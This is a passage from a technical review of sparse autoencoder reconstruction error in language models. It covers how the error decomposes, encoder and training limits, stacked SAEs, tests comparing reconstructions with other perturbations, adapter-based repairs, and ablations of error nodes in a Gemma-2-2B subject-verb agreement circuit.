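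Engels and colleagues propose that the error is the sum of absent features, a dense component of the activation that no sparse code can represent, and an "introduced" error that the SAE makes on features it has learned. The first two should be mostly linear and the third mostly nonlinear. An SAE trained with an activity penalty makes an introduced error even when a latent's direction is correct. If a is the feature's strength and f is the latent's activation, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 a feature of strength 3 gets an activation of 2.8.

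Testing this model required activations with a known composition. An SAE's own reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, were therefore passed through the SAE again with some latents removed and controlled amounts of noise added.

| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated dense component | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
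| The reconstruction | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The regressions separated the two sources well when Engels and colleagues built the activations from the SAE's latents, but failed when they used random directions instead. The method therefore depends on real features being arranged roughly as an SAE's latents are.

### Encoders and earlier layers

If the autoencoder itself introduces much of the nonlinear error, a better encoder might remove it. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the usual encoder, made of one linear map and one nonlinear function, can't always recover the active features correctly, even when the activation contains enough information to identify them. The proof applies when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once. The encoder computes each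 latent from a single weighted sum of the activation, and has no step for working out which combination of latents fits best.

Engels and colleagues kept the decoders of the layer 20 SAEs and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that picks a good combination of latents for each activation. With the same number of active latents, the total unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 percent and the nonlinear error hardly changed, so by this measure the encoder accounts for a small part of the total error.

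This doesn't contradict the theorem, which proves that a gap exists but not how large it is in a language model. Gradient pursuit is also limited to directions learned alongside the weaker encoder, and training a stronger encoder from the start might produce different ones. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt report that more expressive encoders gave more interpretable latents on GPT-2.

Earlier parts of the model explain a little more of the error. Engels and colleagues predicted the layer 20 error from SAE reconstructions of the layer 19 residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs then added to it. Each of these three reconstructions explained 6 to 10 percent of the total error and 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error. The layer 20 reconstruction explained 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but this result is less useful because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that reconstruction.

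In a circuit, a researcher could therefore use a linear map to trace up to about a tenth of an error node to latents one layer earlier. The rest would still need an error node. *ReSAE* (2026) instead removes a linearly predictable component before training and fits the SAEs to what remains. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones, but the model predicted text better when they replaced several layers at once.

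### Narrower data and stacked SAEs

Which features an SAE lacks depends partly on its training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an SAE with 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but the SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of them. A rare concept adds little to the average error, so an SAE trained on general text is less likely to learn a latent for it.

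O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained SAEs on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models using only medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs with similar numbers of active latents. The regressions of Engels and colleagues also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, so the remaining error was both smaller and more purely nonlinear, as one would expect if the medical SAEs had learned features that the general ones lacked.

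Part of the advantage probably comes from the uniformity of the training texts, which were all medical questions in one standard format, so there was less variety to reconstruct. Studies of subject-verb agreement circuits also use uniform text, built from a few sentence templates, but their SAEs are trained on general text. An SAE trained on sentences similar to the templates might leave smaller error nodes, but its latents may not carry over to other text.

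In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) trained up to eight SAEs in sequence, the first on the activations and each later one on the error left by those before it. They compared this stack with a single SAE that had the same total number of latents and comparable sparsity.

| Model | Variance left by one wide SAE | Variance left by eight stacked SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L (one layer) | 5.4% | 3.9% |
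| Pythia-160M | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.2% | 0.5% |

In Gemma 2 2B, the stack removed about nine tenths of the wide SAE's error. Sparse latents could therefore represent much of that error, which came from how the wide SAE was trained or how it encodes. One plausible reason for the improvement is that each SAE in the stack encodes the error left by the previous ones, so the stack encodes an activation in eight steps instead of one.

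The error floor applies at a fixed number of active latents, and the stack has many more active latents per token than any one of its members, so the result doesn't refute the floor. On automated interpretability, the stack's latents scored clearly higher than the wide SAE's in GELU-1L (0.86 against 0.71) and about the same in the other two models. This is mildly reassuring, although even random SAEs scored fairly well on this kind of measure in Chanin's tests. The later SAEs tended to learn narrower features, such as particular numerical references.

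Stacking can also make a circuit larger under the one-node rule, because it moves any task-relevant content in a single SAE's error node into several latents, each of which counts as a node.

### A model with known units

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE's error reflects the activations or the SAE. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem with a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. In each layer, the MLP keeps the 8 largest of its 8,192 activations and sets the rest to zero. Its output is therefore exactly a weighted sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of data SAEs are designed for. The neurons are fairly interpretable, scoring 0.87 on an automated test where guessing scores 0.5.

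The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the MLP in layer 2, each with 8,192 latents, 8 of them active at a time. The best possible decoder would copy the MLP's output vectors.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average cosine similarity of true output vectors to the closest latent |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 3.8% | 0.47 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.71 |

The MLP output has no dense component, and the SAE has room for every feature. All of its error must therefore come from training and encoding. Recovery should be possible in principle, since a standard estimate says that finding 8 active units among 8,192 takes about 8 × ln(8,192 / 8) ≈ 55 dimensions, and the output has 256. (The estimate assumes that the output vectors are sufficiently spread out.)

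The transcoder's encoding problem is easier in one respect, because it reads the MLP's input and can apply the same operation as the MLP, a linear map followed by a top-8 selection. But it also beat the SAE (0.66 against 0.38) when both had only 4 active latents, too few to match that operation. The researchers conclude that training latents to reproduce a computation, and not just its result, pushes them towards the model's real units.

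In the testbed, the SAE leaves an error of 3.8 percent even though a perfect sparse code exists. That is far below the floors of around 20 percent fitted to GPT-4 and Gemma, and in large models the activations themselves may account for most of the difference. The testbed is also tiny, and its SAE reconstructs MLP outputs, whereas the floors are for the residual stream.

More worryingly, the SAE explained 96 percent of the variance with directions that mostly did not match the true ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that directions can be wrong even when the reconstruction error is zero. When activations vary along only one direction, infinitely many TopK SAEs with quite different latents reconstruct them perfectly. For instance, two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) add up to (1, 0), although neither points that way. Ablating the second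 latent leaves (0.5, 0.87), which lies mostly along the vertical axis, where the original activation was zero.

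## What the error contributes to the model's computation

A vector can contain a great deal that a model never uses, so knowing what the error contains isn't enough to tell how much an error node matters. Removing the error does harm the model's performance. O'Neill and colleagues point out that when Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, its loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10 percent of the compute. There are two explanations for this harm, and they have different consequences for circuits.

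### Two readings of the error

One possibility is that the error carries information about the task that the latents miss, such as part of the subject's number. The other is that it only keeps the activation in the range that later layers normally receive, in which case any typical error would do. The two readings predict different results for some experiments:

| Experiment | If the error carries task information | If it only keeps activations in range |
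|---|---|---|
| Remove the error | Performance falls | Performance falls |
| Use the error from a sentence whose subject has the same number | Performance mostly survives | Performance survives |
| Use the error from a sentence whose subject has the other number | The model shifts towards the wrong verb | Performance survives |
| Retrain later layers to work with the reconstruction | Little recovery | Nearly full recovery |

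If the first reading is right, an error node is part of the mechanism, and a circuit that uses it without counting it looks simpler than it is. If the second is right, an error node is more like the normalisation divisors that attribution graphs freeze. The circuit needs it to run, but it doesn't help determine whether the model outputs "is" or "are", so leaving it out of the count does little harm.

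Attribution scores partly separate error that carries information about the subject's number from error the model needs for other reasons. If the error is the same in both sentences of a pair, its score is zero, even if the model would do much worse without it. A high score therefore shows that the error varies with the subject's number and that this variation affects the verb the model predicts.

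Some of an error node's score may repeat what the latents already represent. The activity penalty makes a latent's activation slightly too small, an effect called shrinkage, so part of a feature can end up in the error even when a latent represents it. The score therefore doesn't show that the latents have missed anything.

### Reconstructions against other changes of the same size

Wes Gurnee published an early test of the error's effect in 2024. He replaced residual stream activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For comparison, he moved each activation the same distance in a random direction:

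reconstruction: x → x̂

random change: x → x + ‖ε‖u, where u is a random unit vector.

In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random changes did. For SAEs on the attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The residual-stream gap persisted when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it didn't come from errors building up across the text. He called the errors "pathological" because they seemed to fall in unusually harmful directions.

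But a random direction is a weak baseline. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If most of the variation in its activations lies in 100 of them, a random vector has only about 13 percent of its squared length there. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that real activations lie on plateaus, regions in which small random changes barely affect the output. In one example, the KL divergence barely changed until they had rotated the activation by about 40 degrees. Moving towards another real activation affected the output after a smaller change.

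They did not test SAE reconstructions, and they later lost confidence in the comparison of directions because of a flaw that Heimersheim found with Daniel Lee. Moving a fraction t of the way from x to another activation x₁ gives

x + t(x₁ − x) = (1 − t)x + tx₁.

With t = 0.2, this weakens everything in the original activation by a fifth, as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided the problem by using the difference between two other activations, scaled to the length of the error:

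x → x + ‖ε‖(x₁ − x₂) / ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

A later study confirmed Gurnee's finding that reconstructions change the model's predictions more than equally large changes in random directions do, but the gap mostly closed with a new baseline built from real activations. At layer 6, the reconstructions and the new baseline changed the predictions by nearly the same amount. The study could not explain why the match varied considerably between layers. Artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations worked almost as well as real ones, so the baseline seems to depend on the directions in which activations usually vary, not on any particular features.

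This comparison removes the reason for thinking that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. They are still harmful, since replacing an activation with its reconstruction is about as damaging as mixing in an equal amount of unrelated content. The comparison also counts against a simple version of the range reading, because random directions do less damage than the new baseline even though they take an activation further from where activations normally lie.

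End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, provide similar evidence. Their reconstruction errors are large, but the KL divergence from the model's original predictions stays low until the activation has moved about 50 units, well over half the average distance between two activations at that layer. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these SAEs exploit parts of the activation space that activations rarely occupy. If so, an activation can be well outside its usual range with little effect on the model's predictions.

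Some evidence favours a subtler version of the range reading. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the model responded similarly to real activations and to vectors built entirely from latents, when the number of active latents and the angles between them matched those of real activations. However, the plateaus around the synthetic vectors were weaker than those around real activations. The error may therefore help make the model robust to small disturbances without holding anything specific to a task.

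### Repairing the damage without the error

The prediction in the last row of the table has been tested more directly. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) took SAEs trained only to reconstruct activations and briefly trained them to preserve the model's predictions as well. The extra training closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions.

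Small adapters placed after the SAE's encoder achieved about 60 percent of that gain, and adding them to the retrained SAE improved it very little. Karvonen concludes that the different methods fix the same, easily corrected source of error. The adapters take only the latents as input, so they can't recover information that the latents lack, except by guessing it from related latents. On these figures, roughly 12 to 30 percent of the gap did not come from lost information.

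*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) kept the SAE fixed and made small changes to the weights of the layers after it. In the Gemma 2 models, this closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap. Changing only the next layer, the first to receive the reconstruction, achieved 88 percent of the improvement. Training had not fully converged, so the repairable share may be larger.

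The repair was less complete on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

| Model | Original | With the SAE | With the SAE and adapted layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |

Adaptation recovered about 30 percent of the lost accuracy in the two smaller models, but in the largest model the differences were close to the margin of error. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from how later layers respond to a reconstruction, and much of the rest could come from information the reconstruction leaves out.

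A circuit usually has many SAEs in a row, and the repairable share of the loss increase can then be larger than with one SAE. When Chen and colleagues inserted seven SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B, the loss was 7.83, and adaptation reduced it to 2.78. This removed at least 64 percent of the increase, whatever the original model's loss was. But the adapters also changed layers before some of the SAEs, so the model could have learned to move information into directions that the later SAEs capture. The result therefore distinguishes the two readings less clearly than the test with one SAE does.

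In one recent study, dropping the error improved predictions. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on activations from several layers of Llama 3.2 1B, choosing for each token the layer that mattered most for the prediction. With 64 active latents, replacing the activation at that layer with its reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. They argue that their SAE removes parts of the activation perpendicular to the direction that improves the prediction. However, although the reconstruction itself depends only on the earlier text, they use the true next token to choose the layer, which could account for some of the improvement.

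### Why the size of the error is a poor guide

An error's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. Two equally sparse reconstructions can therefore have the same squared error but lose information about different tasks, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested whether SAEs with a smaller reconstruction error account better for behaviour. It compared how well the separate effects of latents predicted their combined effect in six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B. On subject-verb agreement, unexplained variance had a rank correlation of −0.11 with errors in the predicted sign, so SAEs with a larger reconstruction error did no worse. A measure based on the latents' effects on behaviour had a correlation of 0.43. The pattern was similar for copying text and for choosing between two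 names. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that error nodes are unimportant in a circuit, and researchers have to test the nodes on the task.

### Error nodes in Gemma-2-2B

The most detailed test of this kind is *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a report by Taras Kutsyk, Tim Hua and colleagues on a project at the AI Safety Camp research programme. They studied subject-verb agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2-2B, with prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", using the public Gemma Scope SAEs and scoring nodes with attribution patching. For the residual stream error nodes at two key words, these scores correlated almost perfectly with exact patching. This is reassuring because other tests of attribution patching mostly left out error nodes.

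They first found a problem with the faithfulness measure. They had calculated faithfulness separately for each prompt and then averaged the results. If the full model barely prefers the correct verb, the denominator m(M) − m(∅) is close to zero and the score can be enormous. Two invented prompts show the effect, with m(∅) = 0.5 for both:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
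| Model unsure | 0.6 | 1.0 | 5.00 |
| Model confident | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two faithfulness scores | – | – | 2.75 |
| Faithfulness of the average logit differences | 2.55 | 1.75 | 0.61 |

Kutsyk and colleagues kept only the prompts on which the full model's logit difference was above 4, which reduced the set from 50,538 prompts to 16,433. The average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The remaining scores formed two clusters, with the circuit working well on about half the prompts and failing almost completely on the others.

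Averaging the logit differences before dividing, as in the earlier definition of faithfulness, makes such extreme values less likely, but the scores still aren't always sensible. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a latent circuit that processes one kind of ambiguous sentence, and only 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in Gemma-2-2B.

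### Removing the errors and restoring latents

In the circuit that Marks and colleagues published for this task, the error nodes with the largest scores are in the residual stream at the last token, "hate" in the example. They form a chain through successive layers and connect more strongly to each other than to the latents around them. A latent for plural subjects appears at layer 18, and Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the errors held unfinished versions of it.

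To test this, they mean-ablated the residual stream errors at the last token in every layer except the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored selected latents to their values in the intact model to see whether faithfulness would recover.

| Treatment of the errors at the last token | Latents restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-ablated, except in the last two layers | None | 0.13 |
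| Mean-ablated, except in the last two layers | About 25 at layers 18 and 19 | About 0.8 |
| Set to zero, except in the last two layers | The top 100 at layers 16 to 19 | 1.0 |
| Mean-ablated in layers 11 to 18 | None | About 0.3 |

The 0.13 is important for the comparison with neurons. Marks and colleagues reported that latents alone reach a lower maximum faithfulness, but did not give its value. Here, removing errors at a single token position destroyed most of the model's performance on the task, even though the latents were still available. Counting nodes differently cannot restore that performance.

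The restoration is harder to interpret. Restoring a single latent to its normal value wasn't enough to undo most of the damage from removing the errors, contrary to the original hypothesis, but restoring about 25 was. Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 had little effect. Most of the damage therefore reaches the output through a modest number of latents at layers 18 and 19, which no longer take their normal values.

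Both readings of the error predict this. Computing those latents may require information in the earlier errors, or the model may fail to compute them because its inputs are outside their usual range. The restored values also come from a run that included the errors, so they already reflect whatever the errors contributed.

The errors in layers 20 to 23 stayed ablated throughout, yet the model could still turn the restored latents into the right verb. Later layers therefore don't always need a realistic error to work, which is evidence against the strongest version of the range reading.

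### Which layers matter

Kutsyk and colleagues also ablated the errors in shorter runs of layers. Removing a few adjacent errors before layer 10 had a small effect, and faithfulness usually stayed above 0.8. Removing longer runs of errors did much more damage, and layers 11 to 18 were the critical range. In the early and middle layers, ablating latents with a similar total attribution score did less harm than ablating the errors.

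According to the circuit, attention brings the subject's number to the last token only at layer 16. If that is correct, the last-token errors in layers 11 to 15 can't contain it, which complicates the view that the errors carry the subject's number. They might instead mark the end of the relative clause, which would help attention find the subject. Or some of the number information might arrive earlier by a route that the SAEs miss. The experiment ablated the whole range of layers at once, so it doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities.

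When no latents were restored, zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation for errors, but the choice made little difference for latents. Mean ablation preserves the part of the error that is common to all the sentences, while zero ablation removes it. This suggests that the model relies on a part of the error that hardly varies between sentences of this type. That part could describe the sentences' shared structure or just keep activations in range.

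With latents restored, the order reversed, and zero ablation gave higher faithfulness than mean ablation. The researchers found this counterintuitive, because setting the error to zero should move the activation further from its normal range than setting it to its mean. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* similarly argues that moving activations to implausible values should harm performance much more often than it helps. Nobody has explained the result, and it makes any conclusion based on a single type of ablation less certain.

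### Explanations for the Gemma-2-2B result

Kutsyk and colleagues favour the idea that some features are spread across layers, called cross-layer superposition. The model may build a feature in stages, with each layer adding a part to the residual stream. An SAE trained on one layer might capture the finished feature but not the earlier partial versions, which would end up in the error. This fits the chain of errors leading to layer 18. But the researchers had to extend the idea from one latent to a group of about 25, and they have not tested it directly. They tried to train crosscoders, which use one set of latents to reconstruct several layers, but many of the latents never activated.

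A simpler explanation is that the errors contain ordinary features that the SAEs haven't learned. SAEs are known to miss features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) inserted latents from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller SAE had missed what they represent.

Kutsyk and colleagues doubt this explanation because about 12 SAEs in a row would have to miss the same features, and agreement is very common in English. This objection isn't decisive, because an SAE learns a feature if doing so reduces the reconstruction error enough to justify an active latent, and a feature that is common but small may not be worth a latent in any layer. The SAEs were also all trained in much the same way, so they could well miss the same features.

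Another proposed explanation is that the errors contain redundant features, perhaps older mechanisms that the model learned early in training and never fully discarded. But if the errors held only a backup, the main mechanism should still work without them, and removing them reduced faithfulness to 0.13.

A commenter on the report proposed the range reading. Kutsyk replied that patching in an error node from the paired sentence raises the score of the other verb, so the error must contain something specific to the sentence. The commenter agreed that this makes the range reading much weaker, but noted that both explanations could be true. The patching result is the best evidence so far that error nodes carry task information, although shrinkage in existing latents could produce some of the same effect.

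In separate experiments, Hua trained linear classifiers on the error and found that they could detect properties of a statement, such as whether it was true. At first they did better than classifiers trained on the full residual stream, but that advantage disappeared with a better training method. The error contains information that a classifier can read, but these experiments don't show that the model uses it.

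### Self-repair and the missing experiment

All of these ablations are subject to self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for the removed part. For example, if an error at layer 12 helps attention find the subject, another component may do the same at layer 14 once that error is gone. Ablating a few errors then makes each look less important than it is. Self-repair could explain why ablating short runs of errors had little effect and ablating long runs had a large one, but so could errors that each make a small contribution. Self-repair also affects ablations of latents, perhaps to a different extent, so the comparison between ablating errors and ablating latents is only rough.

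Kutsyk and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and partial. They tested one model, one collection of SAEs and one sentence structure, using only the third of prompts on which the model was most confident. Their finding that residual stream errors are essential is better supported than their other findings, because Marks and colleagues found the same in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The commenter also proposed repeating the restoration experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors separated. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the error might just be keeping activations in range. If the linear part mattered, the SAEs might be missing small features that occupy several dimensions. Representing such a feature would take several latents and reduce the reconstruction error very little.

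Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts wouldn't settle the question alone, because each part has mixed contents and, as Engels and colleagues found, each affects the model's predictions. A more direct test would keep a sentence's latents but replace its error with the error from another sentence of the same structure, once with a subject of the same number (singular or plural) and once with a subject of the other number. If only the second swap changed the verb the model predicts, the error would be carrying the subject's number. Repeating the test on the linear and nonlinear parts separately would show which of them carries it.
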